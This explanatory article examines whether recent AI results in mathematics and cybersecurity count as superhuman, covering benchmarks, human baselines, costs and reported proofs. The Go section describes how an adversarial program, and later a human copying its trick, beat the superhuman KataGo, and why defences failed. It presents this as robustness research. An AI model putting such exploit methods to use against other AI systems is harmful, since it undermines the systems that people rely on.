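# Do AI results in mathematics and cybersecurity show superhuman ability, and which knowledge work might lag behind?

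## What does it mean to call an AI superhuman?

A superhuman AI system performs a task better than the best human experts. The word has had a settled use in chess for decades. In the second half of 2026, people began to apply it to mathematics and computer security, after AI systems proved famous open conjectures and matched or beat many specialists at finding flaws in software. Some also applied it to AI as a whole. These claims need a clear meaning before anyone can judge whether the results support them, or what the results imply for other professional work.

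The argument became public in November 2026. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI far exceeds human abilities and speeds up technological change.

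Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, replied within hours, and NDTV (2026) printed the reply in full. He objected that "level-5" self-driving cars, which can drive anywhere in any conditions, still do not exist. He said most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while companies have billions of hours of driving data. He added that robots cannot come close to what an 8-year-old does with no training.

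Musk named no model and offered no evidence in his post, as El Cronista (2026) pointed out. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, offered an argument the same day. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he reasoned that proving the Riemann hypothesis is intellectually harder than the work of nearly every other field. On this reasoning, AI still lacks knowledge, context and know-how in other fields, but no longer lacks the raw intelligence. LeCun did not dispute the proof, but he doubted the broader claim because AI lacks ordinary skills.

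### Better than whom?

People use "superhuman" for at least four claims, and often take evidence for a weaker one as evidence for a stronger one. The weakest is that an AI does a task better than most people. This is easy to achieve in specialised work, which most people cannot do at all. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays with modest skill does so better than nearly everyone. The second, stronger claim is that the AI outperforms a typical expert, and the third is that it outperforms the best living expert. The strongest is that it outperforms any group of experts with ample time, who can divide the work, check one another and return to a problem after months away.

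The most useful definition of superhuman performance is doing better than the best experts at a stated task, under stated conditions of time, cost and tools. This excludes a program that beats only the average professional. It is also testable, unlike a definition that requires beating every possible team of people with unlimited time, which nobody could arrange. An open problem that a profession has worked on for generations comes closest to testing that stricter definition.

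Chess is the clear case of superhuman AI. Players have Elo ratings, which are computed from their results so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score. With a win counting one point and a draw half, a player rated D points below an opponent should expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game. A serious amateur is rated about 1500. Magnus Carlsen leads the world list for December 2026 with 2804 and is the only player above 2800, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). By the formula, the amateur would score about one point in 1,800 games against Carlsen. In May 2026 the program Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 on the fast-chess list of CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs. Taken at face value, that rating means Carlsen would score about one point in 300 games against Stockfish.

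The second calculation is rougher than the first because programs on the CCRL list play only one another, not people, and a rating has a definite meaning only within its own pool of players. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 3829 for one variant with shuffled starting positions and 4093 for another.

Handicap games measure the gap more directly. Another program, Leela Chess Zero, plays humans after starting without one of its rooks. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that it won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, mostly at three minutes a side plus two seconds a move. In Jerusalem, in November 2025, it played club players and masters who had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while it kept to its fast pace and played up to a dozen games at once. With the rook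 missing, it still won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, but the opposition was much weaker, and its performance was about 600 rating points lower than in the fast games. The Leela team now estimates that at the slow pace, an international master, one title below grandmaster, would be an even match for the program without its rook. More time to think therefore greatly reduces the handicap human players need, but without a handicap the best programs win at any pace.

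Radiology, the reading of medical images, has no such common scale. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, presented a program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The program beat the average of four radiologists on the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, but one of the four scored higher than the program. The result supports a claim about how the typical radiologist performs on one disease, and it rests on a very small sample.

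General-purpose models did worse on harder cases. *Radiology's Last Exam* is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that board-certified radiologists correctly diagnosed 83% of the 50 difficult cases in its first version, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reported that Gemini 3.0 Pro later reached 51% on the same cases. These models are no longer the newest, but their results still illustrate how much a claim of superhuman ability depends on the human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same test. Gemini did better than the trainees but far worse than the board-certified radiologists. The second version of the benchmark has 200 cases and allows the answer "I don't know". According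 to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, many models gave wrong findings with full confidence, which a plain accuracy score would not reveal.

A large study of a specialised program did not settle the ranking either. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a system trained on 18,471 prostate scans and tested on three outside groups of patients. In one screening group, at a strict threshold for raising an alarm, it found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists did, but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In another group, it found about as many cancers as the radiologists, with 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies. The researchers concluded that the system was comparable to standard readings. Unlike in chess, where the rules determine the winner, whether the first result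 counts as better depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy.

### At what cost?

Performances differ not only in strength but also in how much money, computing or time they take. The best-known example is from December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 attempted ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find the puzzles fairly easy, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on a private set. Most earlier language models could solve almost none of them, and GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

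ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on a set of 100 puzzles with six attempts at each puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. The larger run used 57 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, per puzzle. At the prices ARC Prize later applied, the larger run cost $4,560 per puzzle and the smaller run cost $26, compared with about $5 for a person. In the larger run, o3 therefore came near a good human score at roughly 900 times the human price. OpenAI has confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version.

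ARC Prize now requires a measure of cost alongside every score. In its 2025 competition, the leading entry solved 24% of the puzzles on the harder ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. It was much cheaper than a person, but it was not superhuman because it solved far fewer puzzles than people can. Each puzzle in the benchmark had been solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

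How much the price matters depends on the work. Someone has to prove a famous conjecture only once, so a large bill takes little away from the achievement. A hospital pays for every scan, so an AI that reads them slightly better at a hundred times the price is of little use to it. LeCun's remark about 20 hours of practice concerns the training needed to acquire a skill, rather than the price of using it. One reply that NDTV collected was that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training.

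### The "Levels of AGI" scale

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale that grades performance in steps. It separately distinguishes narrow systems, built for a clearly limited task, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

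| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
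| 5. Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with fluent writers. The top level is so strict that Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, one level below it, although they call their placements approximate. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, though it may perform much better on a few. Morris and colleagues expected this unevenness, now often called jaggedness, and urged developers to document it.

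Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count towards generality on their scale, what share of them a system must master, or whether the people in a comparison may use tools. They gave the example of a self-driving car, which it might be best to compare with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scale with treating breadth explicitly, but finds the link between percentiles and levels underspecified and notes that there is no agreed procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks.

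*Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts another criticism, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection to treating systems as either narrow or general. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades generality by how many kinds of task a system masters. A model that proves theorems, writes software and breaks into it fits neither column of the table well. It is far broader than Stockfish, but its strength in those fields doesn't measure its strength in others.

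### Proofs, flaws and verifiers

Mathematics and computer security resemble chess more than radiology in that a machine can often check the result, using a procedure called a verifier. In mathematics the strictest verifier is a proof checker. Mathematicians reading an ordinary proof fill in small gaps and sometimes miss an error. A formal proof spells out every step in a language such as Lean, and a small core program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they meant. Tesla Mag's *La superintelligence arrive* (2026) reports a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis about 17.4 million lines long.

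In security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its protection, and an exploit is a working method of taking advantage of that flaw. For example, a program has a vulnerability if it copies whatever a user types into a fixed-size block of memory without checking the length. An exploit would be an input long enough to spill into the neighbouring memory and written so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions. A tester can verify the exploit by trying it on a copy of the program. A vulnerability reported without an exploit takes more judgement to assess, because code that looks dangerous may be harmless in practice.

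A task is checkable if a verifier can judge its result quickly, cheaply and reliably. Reading a prostate scan is not checkable in this sense, because confirming a diagnosis takes a biopsy and many patients never have one. Even when a task is checkable, a verifier establishes only whether an answer is right. Determining how long the best people would have needed to find the same answer, or whether they could have found it at all, requires evidence about people.

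### A task, a field, or everything

An AI can be superhuman at one task in a field without being superhuman in the field as a whole. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and Morris and colleagues rated it above the world's top scientists at this task. That does not make it a superhuman biologist, because biologists also choose questions, design experiments and interpret the results.

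*This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) likewise describes how radiologists make diagnoses, examine patients and write reports as well as look at images. By early 2026 American regulators had approved 1,041 AI-enabled devices for radiology, about three quarters of all such medical devices, but doctors still did most of the work. To be superhuman in a field, an AI would have to surpass the best experts across most of what the field involves. In mathematics that includes posing good problems and explaining why a theorem holds, and in security it includes judging which flaws matter and fixing them without breaking anything else.

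Musk's claim was about AI in general, and NDTV notes that there is no agreed threshold for calling AI in general superhuman. LeCun's examples count against that claim, but they don't show whether AI now proves theorems better than any mathematician, just as a chess program's inability to drive doesn't show how well it plays chess. Wang's argument depends on the assumption that a system able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics lacks only knowledge and practical context in other areas. Driving is a difficult case for that assumption because the companies already have plenty of driving data.

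## How should a claim of superhuman performance be tested?

A claim that an AI is superhuman compares it with people, so a high score for the AI cannot establish the claim by itself. Anyone judging the comparison needs to know:

- who the people were, and how good they are at this particular work
- whether they had enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try hard
- who chose the tasks, and whether the choice favoured one side
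- how many attempts the AI made, and how many of them failed
- how much people steered the AI towards its answers
- whether the answers could have been in the AI's training data

### Weak human baselines

By the early 2020s, AI systems were outscoring people on popular tests of reading and reasoning, and some researchers considered the tasks solved. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined where the human scores came from. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six. The systems answered every question, but on most tasks people answered only a sample, as little as 3% of the test. Workers on one reading task earned about $3.60 an hour.

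The answer keys also contained errors. One passage describes shower gel as a good substitute for shampoo, yet the key gives "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it. A careful reader would be marked wrong, while a system trained on similar questions may learn patterns in the key and be marked right. The people tested were not experts, either. For example, the testers did not use lexicographers for a task about the meanings of words. Even a fair contest would have shown only that the systems beat ordinary readers.

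Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, pointed out that machine learning lacked a standard method for comparing human and AI performance. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. Its rules on human baselines would suit most fields. Under these rules, a report should give the number of participants, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. It should also give their time limit, tools and incentives, the statistical uncertainty in their scores, and any difference between their test and the AI's.

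Many of these rules draw on a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues, who called for more rigorous and transparent human baselines. They found that baselines often include very few people, and recommended calculating in advance how many participants a study needs to detect a real difference. They also criticised reports that place a model "above human average" without specifying which humans. Testers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, which makes the human and model scores harder to compare.

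*TasteVal* (2026) has a much stronger baseline. It tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, and compares them with 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each researcher had experience directly related to the task and was paid to read for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two researchers attempted each task, with the same time, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the AI systems, and the best attempt became the baseline. The best of two or three specialists may still be worse than the best in the world, but beating them is much closer to the definition of superhuman than beating the average of casual workers.

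### The FrontierMath competition

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems, created by the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems range from undergraduate (Tier 1) through graduate (Tier 2) to research level (Tier 3), and a harder Tier 4 was added later. In 2025 Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to see how well people would do.

About 40 people took part, some of them exceptional undergraduates and the others specialists who had a doctorate or were working towards one. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI or consult anyone outside the team. The top three teams won between $400 and $1,000, and the other participants received $150 each. Their results were compared with those of OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting.

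The teams generally solved between three and six problems, and averaged 19%. The AI solved five, or 22%. Together, the teams solved eight, or 35%, and the AI solved no problem that all the teams had missed. The AI therefore beat the average team by less than one problem, but solved fewer than the best teams and clearly fewer than all the teams combined.

Neither human figure is quite fair. No team had specialists in all four of the advanced subjects, so the average understates what a well-chosen team could do. The pooled score gives people up to eight tries at each problem, while the AI had one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a contestant with a 10% chance on each try would have a 57% chance over eight. Epoch AI judged that the real human level on these 23 problems lay between 20% and 30%,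 a range that includes the AI's score.

Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark, so Epoch AI also reweighted the scores to match the benchmark's mix of problems.

| Basis of comparison | Average team | Solved by any team | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 23 competition problems | 19% | 35% | 22% |
| The same results, reweighted | 30% | 52% | about 37% |
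| Full benchmark, measured directly | no score | no score | 19% |

The result now depends on which scores are compared. The AI beats the average team if both scores are reweighted, but loses if the team's reweighted score of 30% is compared with the AI's actual score of 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI doubted the adjustment because the same method nearly doubled the AI's known score. The easier competition problems were probably easier than others in their tiers. The competition also had only three Tier 2 problems, which carry 40% of the reweighted total, so solving one more of them adds 13 percentage points.

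The time limit probably lowered the human scores. Four or five people working for four and a half hours can spend less than one person-hour on each of 23 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours. The AI needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem, so it might have gained less from a longer limit. However, the choice of problems helped the people. The organisers wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, so they picked problems that needed little background or suited the participants' specialities. If breadth counts, Epoch AI thought that AI was very likely already superhuman on the full benchmark, since no mathematician knows all its fields.

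Epoch AI put the most informative human baseline for the full benchmark at 30–50%. AI has since passed that range. *Epoch AI's GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 for GPT-5.4 Pro, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, which has only about 40 problems. Tier 4 is now saturated, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. The competition had no Tier 4 problems, so it provides no human score to compare with the 98%. The score shows that a single system can solve problems across many branches of mathematics, including problems that take a specialist days, but not how much harder a problem the system could solve.

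Benchmarks also need checking. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a revision of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Small differences between earlier scores, including the scores of people and AI in the competition, therefore deserve little weight.

### Leaked answers and human help

A model that has seen a problem's answer in training may remember it instead of solving the problem. This is a particular concern for FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for its development and has access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI withholds the rest, so a model that had memorised answers should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI holds. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on those problems and 42% on the others. On Tier 4 it did worse on the problems OpenAI holds, scoring 25% compared with 55% on the others. These results show no consistent sign of memorisation,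 though Tier 4 has too few problems to rule out a modest effect.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids the problem by using research problems that its contributors have solved but never posted online. For the second batch, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and expert referees graded the proofs. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that, for seven of the ten problems, at least one system earned a passing grade, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Like the 35% in the MIT competition, this is a pooled score, so a single system may have passed on fewer than seven.

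Human help is harder to measure. People may choose a promising approach, split a problem into steps or tell the model which draft to pursue, and the finished proof may not show this. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that AI companies have produced the most impressive mathematical results internally and disclosed little about their methods. A proof found with expert guidance is evidence about a team of people and AI, and the fair comparison is with people who have comparable help.

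### Counting the failures

In April 2026, Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of mathematics' highest honours, described AI's results on open problems as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). Companies tend to announce proofs but not failed attempts.

Suppose a lab runs its AI on 1,000 open problems and announces 30 proofs. Over the same period, an expert tries five open problems and solves one.

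The 30 proofs show that the AI can solve some open problems. If the lab reports only those, readers can't tell whether the AI tried 35 problems or 35,000. They also can't tell how hard the 30 were, because specialists have worked on some open problems for generations and have barely looked at others.

Once the lab reveals all 1,000 attempts, we can calculate that its success rate is 3%. The expert's higher rate of 20% does not show that the expert is the better mathematician, because the expert probably chose five problems that looked promising and suited their skills, while the lab may have tried everything on a list. Five attempts are also too few to estimate the expert's underlying success rate precisely, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The lab's interval is much narrower, from about 2% to 4%, but it applies only to problems like those on its list.

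The total number of proofs matters for judging their value to mathematics. If each attempt costs $300, the lab pays $10,000 per proof and gets 30 of them, which may be worth far more than the expert's one. To test whether the AI or the expert is better at solving a given problem, someone would have to give both the same problems, chosen in advance, and count every failure.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, did half of this. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. They worked without human guidance or internet access, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or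 3%, and the others solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but the attempt cost $405, so it did not count.

Further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups brought the total to five and cost more than $220,000. They also showed how much luck can matter. GPT-6 Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but solved each of two others in only one of three attempts. If a lab reported only the successful runs, the model would seem equally reliable on all four conjectures.

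According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI lists these solutions separately from the benchmark scores. They amount to a quarter of the problems within three months, but that share is not any model's success rate under the $300 limit.

The test also needs a human baseline. All 68 conjectures had resisted mathematicians, but the benchmark has no score for experts who spend 72 hours on each. A leading mathematician might well solve none in that time, so the AI's 3% success rate does not imply that it is worse than people.

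### Average skill and worst-case skill

A fair test on typical tasks can still miss serious weaknesses. The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far above human level against ordinary opposition. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in a match where he began with a two-stone advantage (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts the value of the head start at about 18 points. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and Shin was not confident he could repeat the result, but no one expects a human to win without the extra stones by playing normal Go.

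A program that is superhuman at normal Go can still lose to abnormal play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring before KataGo responded to the danger. The attacking program was otherwise a poor player, and amateurs could beat it.

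People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, who co-wrote the paper, was one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times. He won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*.

A single rating cannot represent the three-way result in which KataGo beats professionals, the attacking program beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacking program. Under Elo, a program weaker than amateurs would almost never beat KataGo. An Elo rating measures average-case skill, meaning results against the opponents a player normally meets. It does not measure worst-case skill, which is how the player does against whichever opponent best exploits its weaknesses.

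The weakness has proved hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training KataGo on examples of the attack, alternating rounds of attack and defence, and using a different type of neural network. Each defence failed against a newly trained attacker. After nine rounds of the second defence, a new attacker won 81% of games using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, although it did worse when the defender searched more deeply.

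KataGo is still superhuman at Go as people normally play it, but not against every opponent. How much such a weakness matters depends on the task. A mathematician can use a proof checker to keep an AI's correct proofs and discard the failures. A program that defends a network has to withstand whichever attack an intruder chooses, and an excellent average record does not show that it can.

### When people cannot supply the baseline

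Comparisons with humans become less useful once AI passes the best experts, because people can no longer write a reliable answer key for the hardest tasks. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises a May 2026 article by Greg Burnham, who argues that new tests must drop at least one of four features: being text-only, being short, being easy to grade, or consisting of tasks human experts do better.

One alternative is to look for contradictions in a model's answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) gave models related questions whose answers must be consistent. A chess program gave opposing evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that a sporting record would improve and then worsen, which is impossible. A model acting as a judge granted bail to a defendant only after the researchers had added a serious crime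 to the defendant's criminal record. In each case at least one answer must be wrong, even if no human knows the right one. Passing such checks proves much less than failing them, because a useless program that rated every chess position as equal would also pass.

Another method uses problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Epoch AI's collection *FrontierMath: Open Problems* asks for mathematical objects that nobody has found, such as a curve with certain properties, and a program checks each proposed answer. An AI gets four attempts at each problem, and a solution counts only after a mathematician confirms it. The human baseline is that mathematicians have not yet found an answer.

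That baseline has limits. Most open problems ask for a general proof rather than an object that a program can check, so they do not fit the format. The checking programs can also be wrong, and Adamczewski and Bloom note that two problems were removed in July 2026 for that reason. An estimated 10–40% of the problems may have no solution of the required kind, and an AI's failure on those would not show a lack of ability. Requiring a proof in Lean, as Adamczewski and Bloom do for the Erdős conjectures, solves most of these difficulties, but a model may find a good argument and still reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean. Success is also ambiguous, since a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that people happened to miss.

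AI systems could also write the questions. Canary Institute's *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* describes a proposed test in which an AI sets questions that experts with ordinary tools cannot answer, though they can easily verify the answers once revealed. A reader objected that such questions can be easy to construct. For instance, a computer can instantly scramble a secret phrase with a one-way function, which takes no intelligence. Recovering the phrase is practically impossible, but anyone can check it once it is revealed. The test would need a rule that answers come from insight rather than from a secret, and people would have to judge whether each answer meets it.

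The last option is to compare AI systems with one another. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, with separate versions for fields such as mathematics and software engineering. In September 2026 Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 against Fable's 167, so the ranking changes with the field. Like the ratings of chess programs that play only one another, these scores do not measure how far the models are from the best human. McCaslin and colleagues add that testers who compare each new model only with the previous ones may see a series of small steps and overlook how capable the models have become.

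## What has AI proved that mathematicians had not?

Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled a series of problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, in some cases for more than a century. The first was a question about points on a plane, and the last was the Riemann hypothesis. The cases differ widely in how much people steered the AI and how strictly the proofs have been checked. The developers also disclosed different amounts about failures and costs.

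### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a plane. Equally spaced points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Rescaling the grid raises the number to n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

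On May 20, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even a number that small eventually exceeds the term in the conjecture, which shrinks towards zero. Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries create more unit distances. Number theorists already knew these systems well, but their connection to this problem was a surprise.

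The model was general-purpose and had little human guidance. OpenAI tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems to see whether it could contribute to research. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI also published an abridged version of the model's reasoning and its success rate on this problem with different amounts of computing. The announcement does not give the size of the collection or the number of problems the model failed to solve.

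In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture states that if a map defined by polynomial formulas changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map must reverse it. In August, OpenAI published ten results, listed in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. One settled Ehrhart's volume conjecture, about how large a convex shape can be if the only whole-number point inside it is its centre of mass. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes a post in which OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success.

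### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity and f is any outside force. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute based one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, on these equations. The institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two of them, A and B, are that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever. The other two, C and D, are that a smooth flow under a smooth force can break down.

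OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on September 8, 2026, announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force sets a fluid at rest in motion. A vortex then spirals inward and stretches, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. One can calculate the force that any flow would need by rearranging the first equation. It is hard to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while that force stays smooth, because enormous terms in the equation must cancel almost exactly.

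The proof depends on the outside force, because without one a fluid at rest stays at rest. So although it satisfies the official rules, it does not show that an unforced flow can break down. On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

OpenAI's staff steered this effort much more than they had steered the work on unit distances. On September 1 they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. For the Navier–Stokes problem, they told some groups to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a breakdown. They added easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours found that an unforced Euler flow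 can break down.

That success led the staff to move agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler solution. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours writing and checking a Lean version. By OpenAI's account, the shared ideas came from the agents, so people managed the search but did not supply the proof's main ideas.

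OpenAI disclosed more about the cost than it had in May. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million, but the true cost of running the unreleased model is unknown. The agents did not solve the other five open Millennium problems, though OpenAI took agents off them after a few days.

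The result also led to a dispute over credit. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, which helped by suggesting that such problems were within reach. It later learned that the rumours were about work by Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had shown with AI's help that an Euler flow can break down under a smooth force. They had built on several years of work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

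### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI released hundreds of results from the same unreleased model. Understanding AI counted 706 results, but The News' *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs* counted 377. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported 722 manuscripts in 372 "families". A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so 372 is the better count of separate results. Some results make significant progress on a problem without fully solving it.

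The most important results include:

- **The quasi-Riemann hypothesis.** The Riemann zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, extends to complex numbers s. The points where it equals zero determine how far the number of primes up to x can stray from the standard estimate. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly x^(7/8).
- **The Unique Games Conjecture.** Suppose many rules each link two variables, and choosing a value for one variable leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. The conjecture says that it is NP-hard to tell whether nearly all the rules can hold at once or almost none can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.
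- **L = BPL.** Any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve reliably with random coin flips and very little memory, it can also solve with very little memory and no coin flips.
- **Faster matrix multiplication.** Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes at most about n^2.25 steps for very large n, compared with a previous record of about n^2.37. The method is not yet useful in practice.

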